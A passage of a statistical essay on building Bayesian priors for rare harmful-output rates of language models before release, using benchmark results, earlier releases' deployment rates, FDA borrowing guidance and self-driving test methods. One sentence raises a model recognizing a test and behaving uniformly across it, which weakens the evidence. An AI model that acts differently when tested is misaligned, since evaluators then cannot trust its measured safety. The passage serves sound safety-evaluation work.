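The constant factors now cancel, and the distribution of a0 stays as the developer set it until deployment data arrive. In most models, c(a0) must be approximated numerically, but for failure counts it can be computed exactly. For each a0, p has the Beta distribution derived above, and the full prior averages these distributions over π(a0).

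Without deployment data, putting a prior on a0, the weight given to the test data, doesn't correct a biased test. For 17 failures in 300, with a Jeffreys initial prior and a uniform prior on a0, the Beta mean averaged over a0 is 6.5%, more than 200 times the deployed rate of 0.03%.

Ibrahim and Chen's medical example shows how much the prior on a0 can affect an analysis. They used an AIDS drug trial with 823 patients to inform a later one with 183. With a prior mean of 0.5 for a0, the posterior mean was 0.02, so the earlier trial counted for about 16 patients. The missing normalizing constant probably accounts for part of this drop. With a prior mean of 0.99, the posterior mean was 0.53, and the 95% interval for the drug's effect excluded zero only in this case. Ibrahim and Chen found that moderate changes to the prior on a0 had little effect on the intervals, but they advised against relying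 on a single choice.

### What deployment data can teach about a0

Once a developer has both test and deployment data, the normalized power prior can update a0. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, prove that for a broad class of models that includes failure counts, a0 correctly goes to 0 if the two failure rates differ but fails to go to 1 if they agree.

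If the numbers of test and deployment trials grow in a fixed proportion while the gap between the two observed failure rates stays the same, the posterior distribution of a0 concentrates at 0, however small the gap. For a model that fails in 0.10% of simulated replies and 0.12% of real ones, a0 would eventually be near zero, although most developers would call the simulated rate a very good forecast.

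This is less wasteful than it sounds, because the number of test trials is growing too. From a formula that Pawel and colleagues derive for very precise current data, one can work out how many trials the test ends up being worth. With a uniform prior on a0, a0 × n settles near

3 × q × (1 − q) / (gap)²,

where q is the test failure rate. For rates of 0.10% and 0.12%, this is about 75,000 trials. With a million simulated replies, a0 would average about 0.075. With 10 million, it would fall to about 0.0075, but the test would still be worth about 75,000 trials. A prior with that weight has a standard deviation of about 0.012 percentage points, roughly half the actual gap.

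If the two observed rates are exactly equal, a0 does not go to 1. Shen and colleagues show that its distribution approaches a curve proportional to

π(a0) × √[r × a0 / (r × a0 + 1)],

where r is the number of test trials divided by the number of deployment trials. With equal numbers of each and a uniform prior, perfect agreement on an unlimited amount of data raises the mean of a0 only from 0.50 to about 0.58. The most probable value is 1, but values well below 1 are still almost as probable.

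Pawel and colleagues obtained the same result for normal data and, approximately, for counts. If the prior on a0 is Beta(s, t), perfect agreement between the data sets can at best turn it into about Beta(s + 1/2, t), which is equivalent to adding half an observation. In their example, two trials comparing the same pair of drugs for a bowel infection found risk ratios of 1.16 and 1.17, but the posterior for a0 hardly differed from its uniform prior.

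They also suggest a reason. A test and a deployment provide only two data sets for estimating how much failure rates vary from one data set to another. Ten million more replies would make each rate more precise but would not add a third data set. By the same argument, a developer learns more about a0 from many past releases, each with its own test and deployment results, than from a huge amount of traffic for one model.

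Strong disagreement between the old and current data doesn't reduce a0 very quickly. In Pawel and colleagues' limiting case, the current data are perfectly precise and differ from the old estimate by three standard errors, yet the posterior for a0 has only a slight peak at around 0.1.

On release day, the new model has no deployment data with which to update a0, so its distribution is whatever the developer assumed. Pawel and colleagues suggest either fixing a0 from outside knowledge about how similar the data sets are, or using a prior that puts most of its probability on large values if the developer wants agreement to lead to nearly full pooling. Other methods of borrowing data also need deployment data to adjust how much they borrow from the tests. These include meta-analytic priors, which use a hierarchical model, and mixture priors, which combine an informative prior with a vague one.

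### Multiplying the real data instead

A developer could also leave the test data at full weight and count each real observation more than once. Kovaceva, Bálint and colleagues (2019), in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems*, did this for systems that stop or steer a car to protect cyclists and pedestrians. Their prior came from many computer simulations based on real crashes in Germany, and they gave each of their few track tests of a prototype a weight of w = 2.

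In one case, a car turns left at 15 km/h while a cyclist crosses from the left. The simulations gave a Beta(20, 11) prior for the probability of avoiding the crash, equivalent to 20 avoided crashes and 11 crashes. On the track, the car avoided the dummy in the only test at that speed. Counting this test twice gave Beta(22, 11), with a mean of 66.7%.

Counting the test once and giving the simulations a weight of a0 = 1/2 would have produced Beta(11, 5.5), which has the same mean. This holds for any w. If the simulations have A successes and B failures, and the real tests have S successes in m trials, Kovaceva and colleagues' method gives a mean of

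(A + w × S) / (A + B + w × m).

Dividing the top and bottom by w gives

(A / w + S) / ((A + B) / w + m),

which is the mean from a power prior with a0 = 1/w and no initial prior of its own. With an initial prior such as the Jeffreys prior, the two means match exactly only if its pseudo-counts are also divided by w.

However, the two distributions differ in width. Beta(22, 11) has the weight of 33 trials and a standard deviation of 8.1 percentage points. Beta(11, 5.5) has the weight of 16.5 trials and a standard deviation of 11.3 points. With w = 10, the standard deviations would be 6.8 and 19.6 points. Multiplying the real data overstates certainty because a single track test provides only one outcome, however relevant it is. The discount counts that test once and reduces the weight of the simulations.

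In the crash study, the choice of w made only a modest difference, since there were few track tests and the cars avoided every collision in them. The estimated reduction in serious injuries was 58% with w = 0, 60% with w = 2 and 63% with w = 10. Kovaceva and colleagues had some real tests to weight by w, but an AI developer has no real uses of a model before its release, so w would have nothing to multiply. The 17 failures in 300 would still give Beta(17.5, 283.5), with an interval of 3.5% to 8.7%, no matter how little the developer trusted the test.

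## How can the discount be set before any deployment data exist?

A new model has no record with real users on release day, but its predecessors do. Each earlier release has a test failure rate and a deployed failure rate that the developer measured later. The developer can use the average ratio between these rates to center the new model's prior, and the variation in that ratio across releases to set the prior's width.

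### Mapping test rates to deployed rates

Williams and colleagues needed such a mapping to compare their simulation fairly with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's benchmark of hard production cases. Let x be a model's test failure rate in one category and q its deployed failure rate. They assumed

log(q) = α log(x) + β

and estimated α and β separately for each category, by least squares, from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then put GPT-5.4's test rate into the fitted line.

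Without the logarithms, the formula is q = e^β × x^α. If α = 1, the deployed rate is a fixed fraction of the test rate. If α = 0, every model gets the same forecast regardless of its test rate. Logarithms suit the problem because forecasts of rare failures tend to be wrong by a factor, not by a fixed number of percentage points.

A simpler model fixes α at 1 and lets the deployment-to-test ratio vary from release to release:

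log(q / x) = m + e, with e drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation d.

Here m is the average log ratio and d is the spread between releases. The mapping has one more unknown to estimate than this model, which matters a great deal with only three past releases.

### Forecasting GPT-5.4's hate rate

The published figures for hate are:

| Model | Test failure rate | Deployed rate per 100,000 | Deployment-to-test ratio |
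|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | 1/1,026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | 1/418 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | 1/118 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 (measured after release) | 1/146 |

The natural logarithms of the first three ratios are −6.93, −6.04 and −4.77. Their mean is −5.91, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1/370, and their standard deviation is 1.09. Multiplying GPT-5.4's test rate of 5.7% by 1/370 gives a forecast of 15.4 hateful replies per 100,000. The actual rate was about 2.5 times higher.

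The interval around that forecast has to cover the variation between releases and the error in both estimates, m and d. The standard formula for predicting one more value from k earlier ones is

mean ± t × d × √(1 + 1/k),

where t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With k = 3, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30, compared with 1.96 if d were known exactly. The half-width is 4.30 × 1.09 × 1.155, or 5.40 on the log scale, which is a factor of about 220 in either direction. The interval runs from 0.07 to 3,400 per 100,000, or from one hateful reply in 1.4 million to one in 29. It includes the actual rate of 39.0, but it would have included almost any rate.

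Most of that width comes from having so few past releases. If the developer knew m and d exactly, the factor would be 8.4 instead of 220. With ten past releases and the same spread, it would be about 13.

The distribution also has a very heavy upper tail. It puts about 1% of its probability on rates above 100%, which are impossible. If the developer counts those as 100%, the mean is about 1.4%, roughly 90 times the median. Multiplying this mean by the expected traffic would give a forecast determined mostly by the tail.

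The fitted log-log line does no better. From the rounded figures above, its slope α is 0.16, so halving the test rate lowers the forecast by about 10%. The slope is shallow because GPT-5.2's test rate was less than a seventh of GPT-5.1's, while its deployed rate was about half. The line forecasts 19.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and Williams and colleagues got 18.6 using exact counts. Both are about half the actual rate. Fitting two coefficients to three points leaves one degree of freedom, so the multiplier rises to 12.7 and the interval extends by a factor of about 200,000 above and below the forecast.

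Because the slope is so close to zero, the benchmark barely affects the line's forecast, and a developer could leave it out. Averaging the three earlier deployed rates on the log scale gives 19.8 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 410. For hate, this interval is far narrower than the one from multiplying the test rate by the ratios, because the deployed rates varied by a factor of 3.3 between releases and the ratios by a factor of 8.7.

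### Pooling across failure categories

The benchmark covers nine categories, so there are more than three ratios to learn from. None of these models had any extremism failures on it, which leaves eight usable categories.

The simplest way to pool is to keep a separate average ratio for each category but assume that all the ratios vary equally between releases. The developer adds up the squared deviations from each category's average and divides by the degrees of freedom, two per category and 16 in total, which gives d = 0.65. The multiplier falls from 4.30 to 2.12, and the factor for hate falls from 220 to 4.9. The forecast stays at 15.4, with an interval of 3.2 to 75.

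The same pooling works for the forecast that uses only earlier deployed rates. The results for hate are:

| Prior for GPT-5.4's hate rate | Median per 100,000 | 95% interval | Chance of more than 100 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-log line, hate only | 19.0 | 0.0001 to above 100% | 17% |
| Ratio to the benchmark, hate only | 15.4 | 0.07 to 3,400 | 14% |
| Earlier deployed rates, hate only | 19.8 | 1.0 to 410 | 7% |
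| Ratio to the benchmark, pooled spread | 15.4 | 3.2 to 75 | 1.2% |
| Earlier deployed rates, pooled spread | 19.8 | 7.0 to 56 | 0.2% |

GPT-5.4 had benchmark failures in seven of the eight categories, and the actual rate fell inside the pooled ratio interval in all seven. The worst forecast, for self-harm, was off by a factor of 3.0. The median error was a factor of 1.4, about the same as for the log-log lines (1.5) and for reusing GPT-5.2's deployed rate (1.4).

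In the eighth category, non-violent wrongdoing, the benchmark rate fell to 0.0%. The log-log line forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000, and the deployed rate was 11.4. The ratio model would forecast zero unless the developer added a fraction of a failure to the count.

Fitting a separate slope for each category also produces some strange mappings. The eight slopes range from −0.96 to 0.80, and those for sexual content and violent wrongdoing are negative, so a worse test result lowers the forecast. I would be surprised if that relationship were real, since one unusual model among three releases can reverse the sign.

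Pooling depends on two assumptions that could easily be wrong. One is that the spread is the same in every category. The eight estimates range from 0.20 for self-harm to 1.09 for hate. With three releases per category, differences this large could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.3 in Bartlett's test for equal variances). But if hate really is less predictable, its pooled interval is too narrow.

The other assumption, that the categories vary independently, appears to be false. GPT-5.2's ratio was above the category average in seven of the eight categories, and GPT-5.1's was below it in seven. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the benchmark rate fell in all eight categories while the deployed rate rose in three. Training may have improved the model more on prompts like the benchmark's than on ordinary ones. Whatever the cause, eight categories measured on three releases provide fewer than 16 effective degrees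 of freedom, and a better statistical model would include a shift that all categories share within a release.

Pooling can also give a prior for a category with no record. The average ratio over the eight categories is about 1/360. A 95% interval for a new category extends by a factor of roughly 16 either way, allowing for differences between categories as well as between releases.

### Meta-analytic-predictive priors

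Medical statisticians have a general version of this method. Chen and colleagues describe a hierarchical model in which each past study has its own true value, and these values come from a common normal distribution. The *meta-analytic-predictive prior*, or MAP prior, is the distribution that this model implies for the next study. For failure ratios, with r standing for the new model's log ratio, it is

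prior(r) = ∫∫ Normal(r; m, d²) × p(m, d | past releases) dm dd.

The developer forecasts r for every plausible pair of m and d, then averages the forecasts, weighting each by how well its pair fits the past releases. The t interval above is the special case with standard vague priors on m and d.

Chen and colleagues point out that analysts can fully specify a MAP prior before seeing any data from the current study. This makes it more useful on release day than a power prior with an uncertain a0, where analysts need deployment data to learn how much to discount.

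A MAP prior still needs a prior for the spread d, and this choice matters a great deal when there are few past studies. Chen and colleagues use a normal distribution cut off at zero, and they say its scale needs the most attention because it controls most of the borrowing. If the developer uses a half-normal prior with scale 1, d has a 95% probability of being below 1.96, so a ratio one standard deviation above average could be up to seven times the average. The interval for hate is then 0.8 to 290 per 100,000, compared with 2.0 to 120 at scale 0.5. Both intervals use the same three ratios, and their width depends mostly on what the developer believed about d beforehand.

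### From the spread to a discount weight

The spread also determines how much the test counts. The earlier formula for the discount weight, a0 = s² / (s² + d²), also works on the log scale, where s² is the variance of the test estimate and d² is the variance between releases.

With 17 failures in 300 prompts, the test rate is 5.7% and the variance of its log is about (1 − 0.057) / 17, or 0.055. With the pooled spread, d² is 0.42, so a0 is about 0.12 and the 300 prompts count as 35. With the hate category's own spread, d² is 1.18, so a0 is about 0.045 and the prompts count as 13. These weights apply after the developer has multiplied the test rate by the average ratio, because the discount changes the prior's weight but not its center.

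Adding more prompts hardly changes this, because a0 × n approaches a limit as the test grows. With a 5.7% test rate and the pooled spread, that limit is about 40 prompts.

These estimates of d are slightly too large because the past ratios include sampling error from the old tests. The estimates also leave out the uncertainty in m, which makes the discount slightly too weak.

### Robust mixtures

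The new model may be unlike all its predecessors. A *robust* MAP prior allows for this by mixing in a second, vague distribution:

prior = γ × (MAP prior) + (1 − γ) × (vague prior).

The FDA interprets the weight γ as the probability that the past data apply to the new study. Once real data arrive, Bayes' theorem updates the weight:

new γ = γ × Z_I / [γ × Z_I + (1 − γ) × Z_V].

Z_I is the probability of the new data under the informative prior, and Z_V is their probability under the vague one. γ rises if the new model behaves like its predecessors; otherwise it falls and the informative prior loses its influence.

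To see this with failure counts, we can approximate the pooled ratio forecast for hate by a Beta(2.25, 12,500) distribution, which has the same median (15.4 per 100,000) and a similar spread on the log scale, but a thinner upper tail. We then give this distribution a weight of 0.9 and a vague Beta(0.5, 499.5) the remaining 0.1. The vague distribution has a mean of 0.1% and counts as much as 500 observed replies.

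If the first 10,000 real replies contain 4 failures, γ rises to 0.93. If they contain 20 (0.2%), γ falls to about 0.001, and the estimated failure rate is 0.195%. The informative prior alone would give an estimate of 0.099%, because the old releases would still carry as much weight as 12,500 replies.

The second component should cover every rate the developer considers possible, without putting most of its probability on rates that nobody believes. The usual advice is to make it as vague as possible, which works badly for rare failures. A uniform distribution has a mean of 50%, so giving it a weight of 0.1 would raise the prior mean to about 5%, or 500,000 expected failures in 10 million replies. Deployment data would quickly correct this estimate, but the developer has to decide on release day.

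### What the FDA asks of borrowed data

Regulators have thought about borrowed evidence for much longer than AI developers have. The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials came out on January 12, 2026, according to Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*. It is a draft for public comment, which binds nobody, and it will represent the agency's current thinking only when finalized. Several of its requests translate directly:

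- **Relevance.** Drug companies should compare the old and new studies on population, outcome, treatment conditions, measurement method and date. For a model release, this means comparing traffic, failure definitions and graders. OpenAI, for example, had to recompute GPT-5's benchmark rates because its graders had changed since the original system card.
- **Prespecification.** Companies should set the rules for including past studies before searching for them, and explain every exclusion. The FDA adds that it can help to settle the borrowing method before seeing the results that will be borrowed. A developer knows the old models' results already, but can still fix the mapping before testing the new model.
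- **Stated influence.** Companies should report the prior's mean and its effective sample size over the whole plausible range of outcomes, and say how that compares with the size of the new trial.
- **Sensitivity analysis.** Companies should repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors. For hate, the table above does this. The chance of a deployed rate above 100 per 100,000 ranges from 0.2% to 17%, and a developer who published only one row would be hiding that.

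The FDA also allows an analysis to include a parameter for a known bias if there is reliable evidence of the bias's size. This parameter lets the analysis use the precision of the old data while allowing the true values to differ. Here, the average log ratio m is the bias parameter. In a planned trial for children with multiple sclerosis, the analysis modeled how the relapse rate changes with age, to make the adult data more relevant. A log-log mapping from test rate to deployed rate is the same kind of adjustment, but is based on less data.

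The comparison with drug trials is limited because a company that borrows from an earlier trial still runs a new one before the drug is approved, and the FDA asks whether the new trial will collect enough data of its own. An AI developer has only the borrowed evidence at release. The FDA notes that methods that borrow less when old and new data differ often perform better than fixed discounts, but a developer cannot use them before deployment because they need deployment data.

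The product also changes more than in the FDA's main example of borrowing from earlier trials, which involved two trials of the same treatment. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 are different models. The hierarchical model requires past releases to be *exchangeable*. By the FDA's test, this means that seeing the values without their labels would not help you guess which label belongs to which value. The hate ratios rose over the first three releases, from 1/1,026 to 1/418 to 1/118. Three values fall in increasing order one time in six by chance, so this isn't strong evidence of a trend. But there is good reason to expect one, because developers keep training models on the failures they find while the benchmark stays full of old hard cases. A developer who believes in the trend should forecast a ratio higher than the past average.

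### From the simulator to the road

Developers of self-driving cars face a similar gap between simulated and real failure rates. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) propose testing a simulator against a stated tolerance. The simulator passes if, with confidence of at least 1 − α, its estimated failure rate is within ε of the estimate from the road. (This α is an error probability, unrelated to the slope above.) They split the difference between the two estimates into sampling error in the simulator, sampling error on the road, and the simulator's bias. More testing reduces the sampling errors, but reducing the bias requires a better simulator.

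In their worked example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator passes if there is at least a 0.95 probability that the two rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points. A normal approximation puts that probability at 0.83, so the simulator fails. Doubling the simulated scenarios, with 102 near-misses in 4,000, raises the probability only to 0.91, because the 500 road scenarios account for about 86% of the variance in the original comparison. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios, which raises the probability to just above 0.95, and it passes.

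The next step in the example shows how a passing simulator can mislead. Running 50,000 simulated scenarios gives a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. But this interval is for the simulator's rate, and the road estimate of 3.4% lies outside it. The tolerance for the road is still 2 points either way. Zhao and colleagues say that applying the result to the road requires a Bayesian model that includes evidence about the simulator's accuracy, which they leave to future work.

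For language models, the tolerance would have to be a ratio. A margin of 2 percentage points is about 50 times GPT-5.4's deployed rate for hate, which is 39 per 100,000, and Zhao and colleagues note that relative error often matters more in real safety cases. They also warn that when failures are very rare, a small real-world sample will usually contain none. At GPT-5.4's rate, a sample of 500 real replies has an 82% chance of containing no failures, in which case a simulator that produces no failures would match the sample's failure rate exactly.

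The test also needs real data from the system being tested, which a new model doesn't have. The closest substitute is to simulate a model already in use on its own traffic, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.4, and assume the gap will be similar for its successor. The spread then has to come from past gaps, as it did for the benchmark ratios.

### How prior belief changes the testing needed

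A prior from earlier releases can also reduce or increase the amount of new testing needed. In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) work this out for road tests. They model the rate of dangerous events with a *Gamma distribution*, which plays the same role for events per mile as the Beta distribution does for failures per trial. A Gamma(*a*, *b*) prior acts like having already seen *a* events in *b* units of distance. After *k* events in *n* more units, it becomes Gamma(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n*). The system is ready for release once the probability that its rate is below a reference rate reaches a chosen level.

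They cite an estimate of 530,000 miles between police-reported crashes for human drivers. Take this as one unit of distance and require 95% probability that the car crashes less often than people do. By their formula, the testing needed without a single crash depends on the starting prior:

| Starting prior | Belief before testing | Crash-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 0), the limit of no prior distance | Almost no information | 1.6 million |
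| Gamma(1, 1) | As safe as a human driver on average | 1.1 million |
| Gamma(2, 1) | Twice as many crashes as a human driver | 2.0 million |

Under the middle prior, a single crash during testing would raise the requirement to 2.0 million miles, the same as starting with the pessimistic prior. Favorable history reduces the requirement by about half a million miles, which is useful but modest.

That saving is justified only if the history is relevant. Morton and colleagues also assume that testing is spread uniformly over the conditions in which the car will operate, an assumption that red-team results usually break. They warn that favoring some scenarios may lead to incorrect conclusions.

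A developer may not be able to defend a complete Gamma or Beta distribution. Zhao and colleagues describe an alternative, *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance that the failure rate is below some value with 90% probability. The method updates every prior consistent with that statement on the test results and reports the most pessimistic answer.

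## What prior does a test with no failures justify?

Past ratios between test and deployed failure rates don't help when a new model fails none of the test prompts, because zero multiplied by any ratio is zero. The test can still support a prior by ruling out high failure rates, but it gives almost no information about which low rate is correct, so that part of the prior has to come from another source.

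### The rule of three

Suppose a model passes all 520 prompts of a benchmark and the trials are independent. If the failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^520. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.57%.

If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the 95% upper bound after n clean trials is close to 3/n. This shortcut is the *rule of three*, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With n = 520, it gives 0.58%.

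A developer who wants a whole distribution also needs a starting prior. With no failures, the Beta-binomial rule turns a Beta(a, b) prior into Beta(a, b + 520). The table compares three starting priors, each worth only one or two trials:

| Starting prior | Mean after 520 clean prompts | 95% upper bound | Chance the rate is below 1 in 10,000 | Chance it is below 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
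| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.19% | 0.57% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.096% | 0.37% | 25% | 2.6% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 0.019% | 0.11% | 78% | 49% |

The uniform prior reproduces the rule of three almost exactly. But the probability that the failure rate is below one in a million ranges from 0.05% to 49% depending on the prior, although the test result is the same in every row.

A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts passes all 520 about 95% of the time, and a model that fails once in a million passes 99.95% of the time. Passing therefore barely changes their relative probabilities from those in the starting prior. Under the uniform prior, if a model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, there is a 1% chance that it is also below one in a million, both before and after the test. That chance is 10% under the Jeffreys prior and 63% under Beta(0.1, 0.9).

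Discounting the test makes the prior more pessimistic, because there are no failures to discount and a power prior only reduces the count of clean results. With a discount weight of a0 = 0.1, the 520 clean prompts count as 52 and the Jeffreys prior becomes Beta(0.5, 52.5). The mean rises from 0.096% to 0.94%, and the 95% upper bound rises from 0.37% to 3.6%. At 10 million replies a day, the expected number of failures rises from about 9,600 to 94,000. If the test prompts were harder than real ones, discounting moves the prior in the wrong direction.

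The discount matters much less if the developer starts from the previous model's record. With the Beta(0.5, 999.5) prior used earlier, the mean failure rate after 520 clean prompts is 0.033% at a0 = 1 and 0.048% at a0 = 0.1.

### How much can a clean result prove?

Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between two hypotheses, within a fixed testing budget, the *evidential ceiling* of the test. One hypothesis is that the failure rate has an elevated value, p_u. The other is that it has an acceptable value, p_s, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

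[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

A test of 520 prompts with no failures is 0.77 times as likely if the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 as if it is 1 in 2,000. A developer who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still put 44% on the higher one afterward.

The same formula gives the number of clean prompts needed to reach any chosen change in the odds. To lower them to a fraction τ of their starting value, a developer needs about

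n = −ln(τ) / (p_u − p_s)

prompts. The table combines Kaur's sample sizes with the effect of 520 prompts, with the acceptable rate always half the elevated one:

| Elevated rate | No failures in 520: odds of elevated rate | One failure in 520: odds of elevated rate | Clean prompts to halve the odds | To divide by 10 | To divide by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | ÷ 13.7 | ÷ 6.8 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
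| 1 in 1,000 | ÷ 1.3 | × 1.5 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | ÷ 1.03 | × 1.9 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | ÷ 1.003 | × 2.0 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The benchmark is informative about failures that occur once in 100 prompts and nearly useless for failures that occur once in 10,000. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a practical limit. A clean result on that many prompts cannot halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

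In the top row, a single failure can be evidence for either rate. When the elevated rate is 1 in 100, the developer should expect about five failures in 520 prompts at that rate and between two and three at the acceptable one. Seeing only one is therefore evidence for the acceptable rate, although weaker evidence than seeing none. When the elevated rate is about 0.27%, one failure doesn't change the odds. Below that, one failure is evidence for the elevated rate. At about 0.13%, or 1 in 750, it raises the odds of the elevated rate by the same factor that a clean result lowers them. At still lower rates, a single failure shifts the odds more than a clean result does. It comes close to doubling them, while a clean result barely changes them.

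These factors compare two failure rates. If the question is whether the model can produce a certain output at all, a reproduced failure is much stronger evidence than a clean result. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio for a reproduced failure as 1 divided by the probability of a false positive. A clean result barely changes the odds, because a model that can produce the output but rarely does would usually pass too.

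How much the odds need to change depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only when the odds of the elevated rate are below 1/L. With L = 100 and even starting odds, the odds must fall by a factor of 100. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, this takes 9,204 clean prompts, more than four times as many as in the largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur reviewed.

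Defining the acceptable rate as half the elevated one only about doubles the required sample sizes, compared with an acceptable rate of zero. Most of the difficulty comes from the rarity of the failures.

Kaur notes that the mathematics is elementary and that the failure rates are assumptions because published estimates are sparse. The results also require roughly independent trials. Correlated prompts weaken the evidence from a test with no failures, as in the earlier example of 40 prompt families. If the model recognizes the test and follows one strategy throughout, extra prompts add little evidence. Kaur also says the boundary would move if someone found an adaptive method whose required testing grew more slowly than 1/p as failures became rarer.

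### Stating only the beliefs one can defend

A test with no failures barely changes the prior at low failure rates, so the developer's assumptions there matter a great deal. Conservative Bayesian inference, introduced in the previous section, limits those assumptions by using the worst-case prior consistent with a few stated beliefs.

Suppose a developer is 90% confident, from experience with earlier releases, that the new model fails at most once in 10,000 replies. It then passes 520 independent, representative prompts. How confident can the developer be that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000? The worst prior has only two points:

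- It puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000. This is the highest rate the belief allows, and lower rates would make the clean result more likely and raise the developer's confidence.
- It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000. Of all the rates that would make the claim false, this one is the most likely to produce a clean result.

Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the rate it refers to and p for the rate in the claim. After n clean trials, the lowest possible confidence in the claim is

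θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

In this example, the developer's confidence after testing is 0.854 / (0.854 + 0.059), or 93.5%. Reaching 95% takes 830 clean prompts, compared with 2,995 for the classical bound, which uses no prior belief. If the developer had been only 10% confident beforehand, reaching 95% would take 5,710.

This method gives no confidence in any failure rate below 1 in 10,000, no matter how many clean prompts the developer adds. The stated belief allows a prior with zero probability below that rate, and a clean test can't raise a probability that starts at zero.

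*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proves this two-point result for tests with or without failures. Its example is testing whether a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who caused 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. A widely cited RAND Corporation study had estimated that showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a fatality. The conservative method requires 69 million miles given 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million given 10%.

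A single failure greatly increases the testing required under a conservative prior. For a stricter claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, one fatality during testing raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, compared with about 0.95 billion under the Jeffreys prior. After a fatality, the worst prior puts the favorable 90% of its probability at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, one death in 10^15 miles. A fatality would be almost impossible at that rate, so observing one is strong evidence against the favorable belief.

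### Carrying a clean record over to a new version

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to a car that changes after testing, which resembles the release of a new AI model. Version A drives 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support the claim above. The assessor believes with probability φ that version B is at least as safe as A. If φ is 100%, B needs no further testing. If φ is 99%, B needs about 19 million miles without a fatality, and if φ is 80%, it needs about 170 million.

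The last figure is more than the 69 million that A needed, because the assessor had 90% confidence that A met the strict engineering goal but has no such direct belief about B. The formula gives a similar pattern for the chatbot example. If the old model passed 830 prompts, the new one would need to pass about 240 prompts without a failure at φ = 99% and about 2,200 at φ = 80%.

In this model, a longer clean record for the old version, A, can eventually increase the testing that the new version, B, needs. The worst prior includes a small probability that A is nearly perfect and B is just bad enough to fail the claim. As A accumulates clean miles, a nearly perfect A becomes more probable, and so does this scenario. A's record alone then can't settle whether B meets the claim.

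### The worst prior depends on the question

A developer may want the expected failure rate instead of the probability that the rate is below a limit. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior that is conservative for one of these questions can be optimistic for the other. In the chatbot example, the worst prior for the expected rate puts the unfavorable 10% at about 1 in 480, whereas the earlier two-point prior puts it just above 1 in 1,000. The expected rate is 17.5 per 100,000 replies under the worst prior and 15.9 under the two-point prior.

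Before the test, the worst case for the expected rate was about 10%, since the belief allowed the unfavorable tenth to fail every time. The 520 clean prompts reduced it to 0.0175% by making such high rates extremely unlikely. For large n, the worst-case expected rate is approximately

ε + (1 − θ) / (2.72 × θ × n).

Further testing shrinks only the second term, which is already smaller than ε at n = 520. The result is well below the 0.096% from the Jeffreys prior because it uses the developer's 90% belief, which the Jeffreys prior does not include. The lower estimate is justified only if that belief is justified.

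Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out the worst case for the probability that software handles its next m tasks without a failure. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, 4,602 tasks without a failure give a 99% probability that the next 46 will all succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates and allowed any distribution within each range. The number of failure-free tasks needed rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges began and ended. The uniform prior's assumed shape within those ranges had therefore reduced the required testing by roughly nine tenths.

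They describe conservatism as relative, because the worst prior depends on the question, the data and the beliefs the assessor can justify. Some beliefs are too vague to support any claim. With only two ranges, one observed failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, however many tasks succeeded. The calculation also assumes that tasks are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a large effect.

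For self-driving cars, the strong prior belief can come from simple safety systems that engineers verify separately, such as one that stops the car. Language models rarely have an equivalent. A developer could base the prior on earlier models' failure rates in deployment or on the results of a deployment simulation, but should then not count that evidence again in the likelihood.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

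So far, each prompt has counted only as a pass or a failure. But a prompt that draws a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries is far more worrying than one that does so once in a billion, and both usually pass. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* uses this difference to forecast failures that the test didn't contain. The method has four steps:

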